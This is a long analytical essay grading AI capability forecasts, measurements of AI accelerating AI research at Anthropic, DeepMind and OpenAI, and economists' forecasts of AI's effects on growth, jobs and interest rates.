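In October 2025, Amodei said that the 90% prediction had come true within Anthropic and at some of its customers, though the original prediction was not limited to those companies. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) doubted even this narrower claim. Whether it is true depends partly on what counts as code. Programmers use AI to write many short scripts that they run once and discard, so AI's share of all code written can be much higher than its share of the code that goes into products. Even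 if AI writes 90% of the lines, programmers may not get much more done, since the last 10% may take most of their time.

By March 2026, Amodei's forecast looked premature but not absurd. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that he was not exactly right, but wrong only because his remark was too simple. The blogger had saved the quotation for a year, expecting to laugh at it.

Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months* argues that Amodei's January 2026 prediction merely pushed back the deadline of an earlier one. This is only partly fair, because the new prediction covers all of a software engineer's job, not just writing code. Amodei also said "might", which makes the prediction almost impossible to refute.

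Anthropic's most important forecast will be tested in the next few months. Amodei wrote in 2024 that "powerful AI", his term for systems more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, "could arrive as early as 2026". The company later said it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that this will be clearly false by mid-2027, and notes that some of the company's statements imply a probability above 50% while others sound weaker. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* adds that Anthropic has an incentive to say its predictions were basically right, although its plans for reducing the dangers of AI depend on people trusting what it says about its models.

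Altman's prediction that agents might "materially change the output of companies" in 2025 can be graded as right or wrong. Anthropic's coding agent was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025, so agents had joined some workforces, but outside programming they did little that year. *AI 2027* made nearly the same prediction, that AIs in 2025 would "function more like employees", and its authors graded that prediction as fairly accurate.

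Musk's prediction is the clearest failure. *2025 in AI predictions* calls it mostly false, but adds that AI's abilities are too uneven for a simple comparison. Models in 2025 could recall far more facts than any person but could not reliably do many ordinary office tasks. Musk's newer deadline for AGI, the end of 2026, is less than four weeks away.

### Sceptics

Gary Marcus publishes a list of predictions every year, which makes his record easier to check than most. He correctly predicted that nobody would build AGI in 2025 and that people would hype agents that were still unreliable outside narrow uses. *AI 2027* also describes the agents of 2025 as "in practice unreliable". Kokotajlo expected superintelligence within a few years and Marcus thought the whole approach was mistaken, yet they gave nearly the same description of 2025. Marcus's correct predictions for that year are therefore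 no evidence for his view over Kokotajlo's.

Marcus has also made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about how many of ten difficult tasks AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-calibre discoveries. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus expected no single system to solve more than four of them by the end of 2025. He appears to have been right, since several of the tasks were well beyond any system at the time. The bet is still open, and a few of the tasks have become much easier. One is translating a written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check, as OpenAI's model did with the Navier–Stokes proof in September.

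Marcus's record is worse where he has called something impossible or absurd rather than unlikely soon, as with Schmidt's forecast about mathematics. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, has a similar record. In a January 2022 interview he said that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. ChatGPT could answer such questions by the end of that year. LeCun had drawn a firm conclusion about all future models from a real weakness in existing ones, as Dreyfus did in the 1960s.

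LeCun's forecast that human-level AI is about a decade away can't be judged yet. His broader argument, that AI needs to learn from the physical world as well as from text, has held up better. Robots remain far behind chatbots, and today's leading models also train on images and the results of their own actions. This evidence doesn't rule out language models reaching human level at work done on a computer, which is all that most definitions of AGI require.

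Some sceptics of short timelines have checked their own forecasts. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports a large underestimate. Its author had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times longer on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks, but it turned out to be about 20 times longer. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's. The correction supports both sides, because AI improved faster than this sceptic expected on work a computer can check but still lags on messier work.

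### Why the ledgers disagree

Reviews of whether AI predictions come true reach opposite conclusions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one of five settled predictions as correct. Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated AI, and that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic.

AI Forecast Ledger and Todd differ mainly in the predictions they chose. The ledger collects what it calls the "loudest" claims. Its four misses are Amodei on code, Altman on agents, Musk on superhuman AI and Hinton on radiologists, all of whom predicted too much too soon. Its one hit is a bet by the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Cautious forecasts are less likely to become famous, so the ledger has no settled entry for the AI researchers who underestimated progress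 in mathematics. Todd looked at survey and panel forecasts of benchmarks, revenue and mathematics, where underestimates were common. The ledger also has only five settled predictions, and one success in five is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

The second difference is how they treat predictions that come true late. If something predicted within six months takes twelve, it counts as a miss on a ledger, while Todd would call the prediction slightly early. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. That was wrong, with a Brier score of 0.36, but a different OpenAI system solved one about eight months after the deadline. The median researcher in AI Impacts' 2024 survey was off by decades, so anyone deciding how to prepare would have learned more from McLau's forecast.

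Todd is generous to the leaders, however. His rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and 18. By the method Lifland and Kokotajlo used to grade their scenario, that is 33–100% of the predicted pace. *AI 2027*, at 70–90%, was therefore at least as accurate as the typical company leader, and it covered a much longer period. The leaders' delays look small only because they were predicting a few months ahead. If their five-year forecasts are wrong by the same proportion, the events they predict could come up to ten years late.

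Graders also rewrite predictions so that they can score them. AI Forecast Ledger marks Hinton wrong because the number of radiologists grew, but the prediction it quotes is about whether AI would read scans better than they do. Its grades for Amodei and Altman also depend on whose code and which companies it counts.

The State of AI Report avoids some of these problems, because its authors write about ten predictions a year with a one-year deadline and later grade all of them. Their overall record of 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses hides large differences between subjects. The table covers predictions made up to 2024, with half credit for partial hits:

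| Subject | Predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Industry (products, adoption, companies' behaviour) | 10 | 75% |
| Research | 16 | 63% |
| Hardware | 8 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 38% |
| Investment | 4 | 38% |

The *State of AI Report* was better at predicting what AI developers would do than what governments and investors would do. The samples are small, but the errors in *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* follow the same pattern. Many of the report's failed predictions came true after their deadlines. In 2018 it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, and by 2022 chips were at the centre of that dispute. In 2023 it predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, which also happened after the deadline.

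Their latest results were among their worst, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses for the predictions made in 2025. Counting only full hits gives a success rate of 20% for the year, the same as AI Forecast Ledger's, while including partial hits raises it to 70%.

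## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Both sides of the debate treat *AI research acceleration*, the factor by which the use of AI speeds up progress in AI itself, as close to decisive. The forecast by Kokotajlo and his colleagues depends on it rising steeply. Otherwise, AI would keep improving at roughly its past pace, and superintelligence would arrive many years later. Narayanan said in his AI as Normal Technology keynote that he was not very worried about recursive self-improvement, but it is his main example of a discontinuity that would make his framework no longer useful.

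### From faster coding to faster progress

Davidson modelled a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves it, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. If each generation of AI makes research 40% faster, but the next generation takes 20% more research to produce, then a first step of 12 months is followed by steps of 10.3 and 8.8 months, and progress keeps accelerating. If each generation instead takes 50% more research than the last, the next two steps take 12.9 and 13.8 months, and progress slows even though each generation still makes research 40% faster. A large speed-up today therefore doesn't prove that an intelligence explosion will follow.

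The first link in the loop is weaker than it looks, because researchers also have to run experiments, which take computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose AI doubles the speed at which researchers write code, which used to take half their time. A project that took ten days now takes seven and a half, so the researchers are 1.33 times as productive. If they have no more computing power for testing ideas than before, software progress (better algorithms and training methods) speeds up by only 17%. AI also improves because companies train models with more computation, which faster coding doesn't affect. If this added computation accounts for half of all progress, as the *AI 2027* team assumed, the overall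 gain is 9%.

| | Speed relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Writing code | 2.00 |
| Researchers' work as a whole | 1.33 |
| Software progress | 1.17 |
| AI progress overall | 1.09 |

On the same assumptions, researchers would have to become more than seven times as productive to double the overall pace of progress, and nearly five times as productive to speed it up 1.7-fold. This is why Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold is a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

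The exponents are guesses. If experiments were a strict bottleneck, extra code would add nothing. The gains would be larger than in the table if AI also helped researchers choose better experiments, because they would learn more from the same computing power.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most thorough outside measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR examined Anthropic's benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training computation, records of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic provided most of what METR asked for, but withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

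METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. Since October 2025, this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that an earlier estimate, which left out Anthropic's newest unreleased models, was about 1.7.

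Most of the METR staff on the project concluded from all the evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that different ways of analysing the benchmark scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

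The last figure suggests another possible explanation, that Anthropic was catching up. Naam had made this argument in the spring about Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos #3*, he found that the model was far above Anthropic's trend but not above the industry's, because earlier Claude models had consistently scored below OpenAI's. Greenblatt disputed that this analysis was meaningful. METR warns that Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But catching up can't easily explain why Anthropic's progress would remain fast once it was ahead.

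METR also says it may have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data and the index had at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

The size of the acceleration surprised most forecasters. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and even the most aggressive AI Futures forecast had put the chance of a speed-up this large below 4%.

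### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and the 1.7-fold figure is based on this estimate. It is confident that the most obvious alternative explanation, faster growth in Anthropic's training computation, did not occur. But it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Tadepalli argues that METR's 80% also includes the effect of more computing power for experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy more of this research compute, since the researchers' extra ideas would otherwise go untested. Research compute is separate from the training computation that METR ruled out. If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain under Greenblatt's formula, and 55% of 80% is 44%. Tadepalli likewise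 puts AI's share below half, and says this doesn't depend on the exact formula.

The two estimates partly measure different things. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power only because AI had made it useful, AI was still the underlying cause. But if half of the acceleration came from chips, it will be harder to repeat, because a company has to pay for every new chip, whereas it can copy a model at almost no cost. Tadepalli also thinks that limits on research compute would be a more effective form of regulation in that case.

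Benchmark scores have accelerated before for reasons other than AI speeding up AI research. In April 2026 Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of the four measures it examined and none on the fourth. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. Human researchers can produce such a change in method, and on a graph it can look the same as AI speeding up its own development.

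METR had to rely partly on interviews and surveys to separate these causes. Employees said that AI mainly assisted researchers rather than working autonomously, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. The extrapolation assumes no bottleneck gets in the way. METR saw no evidence of one that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident about this because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data.

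### The redactions and the interests involved

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

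Anthropic said it had removed information that could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give rivals "a roadmap". This reason is plausible, though a company protecting its commercial secrets would have made the same redactions.

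Anthropic had two reasons to prefer a high figure. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like rapid progress. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called in September for the industry to slow down, and evidence of acceleration strengthens that case. But the company also had a reason to prefer a figure below two. Cotra explains that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason.

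In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company gave a less certain account in private. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

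METR has interests too, since it relies on AI companies for access and might lose that access if it offended one. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but the companies let it use their models for free. In this case, METR publicly contradicted Anthropic on a sensitive point, which is some evidence of independence.

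### What companies report about their own automation

Anthropic has reported increases much larger than twofold. It said in an October securities filing, described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), that Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September. Amodei had predicted that Claude would reach that share a year sooner. Daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

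Code output can grow 45-fold while the pace of progress doubles, partly because AI often uses more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial of software developers, those allowed to use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a comparable task. When code is easy to produce, people also write programs they would previously have skipped, and those programs are worth less on average. Counts of code can show that work has changed, but they are a poor measure of how much more research gets done.

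The 26% figure is more relevant because it concerns who leads the work. But Anthropic's models did the rating, and the company decided what counts as leading. If the rating was consistent, the figures might still show the direction of change, since a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to be explained by small errors. Anthropic also chose which figures to publish, and it has a commercial interest in showing that Claude can do a skilled researcher's job.

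Another common measurement is employees' own estimates. In spring 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Soon afterwards, Anthropic reported that its staff felt about four times as productive with Mythos Preview. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, by autumn users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

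Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets the figure, on the most straightforward reading, to mean that Anthropic would value AI as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast without it. Few employees are likely to have had that comparison in mind. Someone may be 12 times as fast at the tasks they now give to AI without producing 12 times as much value.

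METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report in May for relying on a survey of this kind. It considered the survey weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and their framing could influence the answers. Anthropic's survey on Claude Opus 4.6 had only 16 respondents, whose estimates of the gain ranged from 30% to 700%. The autumn figure came partly from informal polls on the company's Slack. Under Greenblatt's formula, a real 12-fold gain with no extra research compute would raise the overall pace about 2.5-fold. The employees' answers therefore fit METR's estimate only roughly, and only under the assumptions used above.

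### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

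A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He meant that AI was helping to build its successors, a much weaker claim than that it was replacing the researchers. AI could contribute a lot to each new model without raising the pace if progress from other sources had become harder, or the situation may have changed since the data for the October report. Both accounts are DeepMind's descriptions of itself, and an executive giving an interview has more reason to sound impressive than the staff who compile a capability index.

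If DeepMind's October report was right, coding can be highly automated while progress continues at an ordinary pace, as the arithmetic above suggests. The report is also a reason not to apply Anthropic's figure to the whole industry.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) gives the company's record of *pretraining loss* on its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the log score with the sign reversed, averaged over small pieces of text, so lower is better. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the amount of computation and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

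Pretraining loss has an advantage over benchmarks, because a model can't reach a perfect score and developers don't choose new tasks every year. It also reflects the basic quality of a model before any further training. But a sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls doesn't mean AI is becoming useful seven times as fast, because the relationship isn't one to one. It also doesn't show whether AI caused the change, since a larger training run and a better algorithm both reduce the loss, and either a person or an AI could have devised the algorithm. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests it doesn't think AI has done so yet. OpenAI also selected the data, and a record of rapid progress helps it attract staff and investors.

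### The trial in which AI slowed programmers down

None of these companies has measured what its researchers would have achieved without AI. METR measured this for programmers in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task.

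The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had to write instructions, wait for the AI and correct its work, and they already knew their projects so well that it could help them little. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%.

The trial is still the best evidence that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work. It is weak evidence about AI's effect today, because the tools date from early 2025 and few of the developers had much experience with them. It also measured individual tasks, not the progress of a research team.

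The developers in METR's study thought they were working 1.25 times as fast as without AI, but they actually worked about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.5. If Anthropic's employees overestimated by the same factor, their reported 12-fold gain would really be eightfold, which is still very large. The error could be larger for people who use AI all day and work for the company that sells it.

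METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part and others withheld the tasks where they expected it to help most, a problem the first trial had largely avoided. METR (2026) thought the true speed-up was probably larger than these estimates and changed the study's design.

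AI's popularity has made its effect on research speed harder to measure by experiment. The people who benefit most from AI are the least willing to give it up, so those who remain in a trial don't represent everyone else. A company could still randomly assign AI to teams or projects to separate its effect from other changes, but this would slow some of its own research.

### Can agents do research by themselves?

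Narayanan and Kapoor's group tested a more demanding ability, open-ended AI research. In this kind of research, nobody has specified in advance what the answer should look like, so a computer can't simply score the result. Narayanan and Kapoor present the group's August 2026 essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, as early evidence from two case studies. A case study lets experts examine the work and see where an agent goes wrong, which a benchmark score doesn't show.

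But two cases can't give a success rate, and they don't measure how much faster people work with an agent's help. They also aren't evidence about models that outsiders haven't seen. Three of the unreleased models in METR's assessment finished training between July and October. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stake in the result as well, since their thesis is most at risk if agents can do this work.

Their finding is still compatible with METR's. McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But researchers who choose the problems themselves can progress much faster if AI writes the code, runs the experiments and analyses the results. This speedup depends on the researchers' judgement, so it may level off once AI does everything else. AI has to acquire that judgement too for the dates in the fast forecasts to hold.

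## Economic forecasts and the economic record so far

Faster AI research affects most people only once it changes what the economy produces and who gets paid for it. Economists' forecasts of AI's effect range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to growth of more than 30% a year. The economists use similar models, so most of the gap comes from a few assumptions.

### Acemoglu's calculation

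The best-known low forecast is by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplies two numbers:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

0.66% ≈ 4.6% × 14.4%

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. A gain of 0.66% over ten years is less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

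Acemoglu calculated each input by multiplying two figures. For the share of the economy affected, he started from an estimate that AI could help with tasks making up about 20% of the economy. A study of computer vision found that 23% of the tasks it could do would be profitable to automate within ten years, so he multiplied the two figures to get about 4.6%. For the cost saving, he averaged the results of two experiments, on writing and customer service, to get a 27% reduction in labour costs. Labour is a little over half of all costs, so the total saving is 14.4%.

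The 23% is the weakest of these numbers, because a company that automates visual inspection needs cameras and a custom-built system, while an office worker can start using a chatbot for a few dollars. By the end of 2025, generative AI was assisting an estimated 5.7% of American work hours. Hours assisted and tasks affected are different measures, but if AI saved as much on that work as Acemoglu assumed, productivity would already be 0.8% higher, more than he expected for the whole decade.

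A much larger forecast requires much larger inputs:

| Tasks affected | Average cost saving | Gain over ten years | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07 points |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.3 points |
| 20% | 30% | 6% | 0.6 points |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 1.8 points |

The forecast in the third row is close to those of several other economists. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year from Filippucci and colleagues and 0.5 to 1.3 from Aghion and Bunel. If the forecast in the last row proved correct, total factor productivity growth would nearly triple from its 2025 rate of about 1%.

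Neither input can exceed 100%, so the formula cannot give more than a doubling of productivity. It is an approximation for small changes, and it assumes that research continues as before. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* calls this assumption the paper's biggest flaw because it leaves out the most important ways AI could affect the economy. For example, productivity growth might double if researchers in more fields could make discoveries by using more computation.

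### How growth could become explosive

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) define explosive growth as world output rising by at least 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate. They give about even odds that widespread automation followed by such growth will occur by 2100.

Today, a richer economy can buy more machines but not more people. If AI can do people's work, the economy can expand its workforce by buying more AI. That AI produces more output, which pays for still more AI, and some of it does research that makes the rest more productive.

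In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, output is *A* × *K*^β, where *K* is all capital, including AI workers, and *A* is productivity. Estimates for the United States suggest that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%, or a factor of 2^0.32. If β is 1, doubling both capital and research effort multiplies output by about 2.5. Whenever β is above 0.68, each doubling of inputs more than doubles the resources available for the next one, so growth keeps accelerating.

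Explosive growth is possible even without better technology if AI workers are cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that hardware matching a human brain would cost about $15,000 per worker. At that price, an economy that invested about 20% of its output could grow by 30% a year. If the brain performs ten times more computation than they assumed, the hardware would cost $150,000 per worker, and the economy would have to invest all of its output to grow that fast. But they expected hardware prices to halve every two and a half years, which would bring the price back down to $15,000 in a little over eight years.

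They consider regulation one of the more serious objections but think it is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and restricting exports of machinery. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway. Land and energy are harder to dismiss as obstacles, because an economy can't quickly produce more of them.

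### The bottleneck objection

The most influential reply is *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), in which the growth economist Charles Jones and his colleague Christopher Tonetti model the economy as a chain of tasks that are all necessary. The slowest tasks limit total output, however cheap the others become.

How much they limit it depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If AI did a set of tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

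(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

where *s* is the share of GDP that those tasks account for now. Software is about 2% of GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% with the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer. Doing half of all human work infinitely well, which is about a third of GDP, would raise it by less than 20%.

Erdil and Besiroglu use the same kind of production function and get far larger numbers. In one of their examples, AI does 90% of tasks almost for free, σ is 0.5, and output rises 100-fold. With σ at 0.3, the gain would be 27-fold. The rest of the difference comes from their assumption that all the people and machines freed from the automated tasks move to the remaining 10%. If they stayed idle, the 27-fold gain would shrink to less than threefold. Jones and Tonetti's static examples leave out this movement, so they understate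 what a flexible economy could gain over time. However, a 100-fold gain requires displaced office workers to be equally good at whatever work is left.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with AI helping to produce ideas. If machines improve at their historical pace across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would otherwise be. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

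Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, accepts much of the analysis but expects automation sooner, and therefore growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of the version discussed there.

On this view, AI can progress rapidly while the economy grows slowly. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws that conclusion from a recent essay by Jones, who accepts that AI's capabilities will keep growing fast. But the same reasoning does not imply that AI is safe. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that breaking one link is enough to break a chain, so an AI that is superhuman only at programming could still do great damage by hacking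 the financial system.

### What economists forecast under each scenario

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public for their forecasts. The survey took eight hours on average, and only a small fraction of the 4,866 experts contacted were willing to take part. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates.

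Respondents considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios much like LEAP's, which describe what AI can do by 2030, not how many people use it. In the moderate one, AI can do almost any freelance software job that takes a person five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people do. On average, the economists gave the scenarios chances of 39%, 47% and 14%. These were their median forecasts for the United States:

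| | 2025 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year, 2025–2029 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Growth in output per hour, 2030 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Growth in output per hour, 2050 | | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Labour's share of output, 2030 | 55.5% | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Labour's share of output, 2050 | | 52% | 50% | 45% |

Without assuming any scenario, the economists expected growth of 2.5% a year, which is above most official forecasts. In the rapid scenario, they expected growth of 3.5% around 2050 and the AI experts expected 5.3%, both far below 30%. To explain why growth would not be higher, the economists most often cited slow adoption, as with electricity, as well as ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

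The economists expected jobs to change more than growth. About 62% of American adults now work or are looking for work. The economists expected this share to be 55% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 59% if it is slow, a difference of roughly 10 million people. They expected unemployment of only 6% in the rapid scenario, because people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. They were also very unsure, and their combined forecasts gave about a one-in-seven chance that this share would be below 45% by 2050 in the rapid scenario.

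Karger and colleagues then divided the variation in the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 by source. Each economist's own uncertainty accounted for about 84%, disagreement about growth within a given scenario for 16%, and disagreement about which scenario would happen for only 0.3%. The economists therefore disagreed almost entirely about AI's effects rather than its progress.

This result partly follows from how small respondents thought the effects would be. If rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to growth, an economist who gives it a 20% chance will forecast 0.13 points more growth than one who gives it 7%. For someone who thinks rapid progress would bring 30% growth, the same difference in probability changes the forecast by several points. The result therefore describes disagreement among economists, and doesn't show that economists and people like Kokotajlo disagree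 only about economics, since few respondents seem to share his expectations about AI. Respondents may also have interpreted "rapid" differently, which would make a disagreement about AI look like one about its effects.

### Would interest rates show it?

Investors also forecast the future, and they lose money if they get it wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI, real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, would be high. Their argument uses a standard equation:

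*r* = ρ + σ*g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including for the chance that they will be dead, σ is how much they dislike uneven consumption over time, and *g* is expected growth. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. A high risk of extinction also raises rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they don't expect to see.

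The real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or the market was badly wrong, in which case investors could profit by betting on higher rates.

A simple calculation shows how much expectations about AI should raise interest rates. Suppose investors see a chance *p* that, within ten years, AI will kill them or make them so rich that extra money is worthless to them. A bond that pays out in ten years is worth only (1 − *p*) times as much to them, which raises its yearly yield by about −ln(1 − *p*) ÷ 10. A 10% chance adds about one percentage point, and a 50% chance adds about seven. Less extreme outcomes would have a smaller effect.

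The equation leaves out several things. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI creates new products, such as treatments nobody can buy today, people may save to afford them. Uncertainty can also make people save more. If most of the gains go to a few people, everyone else still needs savings. Chow and colleagues reply that wealthy investors have the most influence on rates.

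The best direct test is Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026), which examined American bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. On average, yields at some maturities fell by more than 0.1 percentage points and stayed lower for about six weeks, whereas the simple theory predicts a rise. Yields fell most around releases after which Metaculus users expected AGI sooner.

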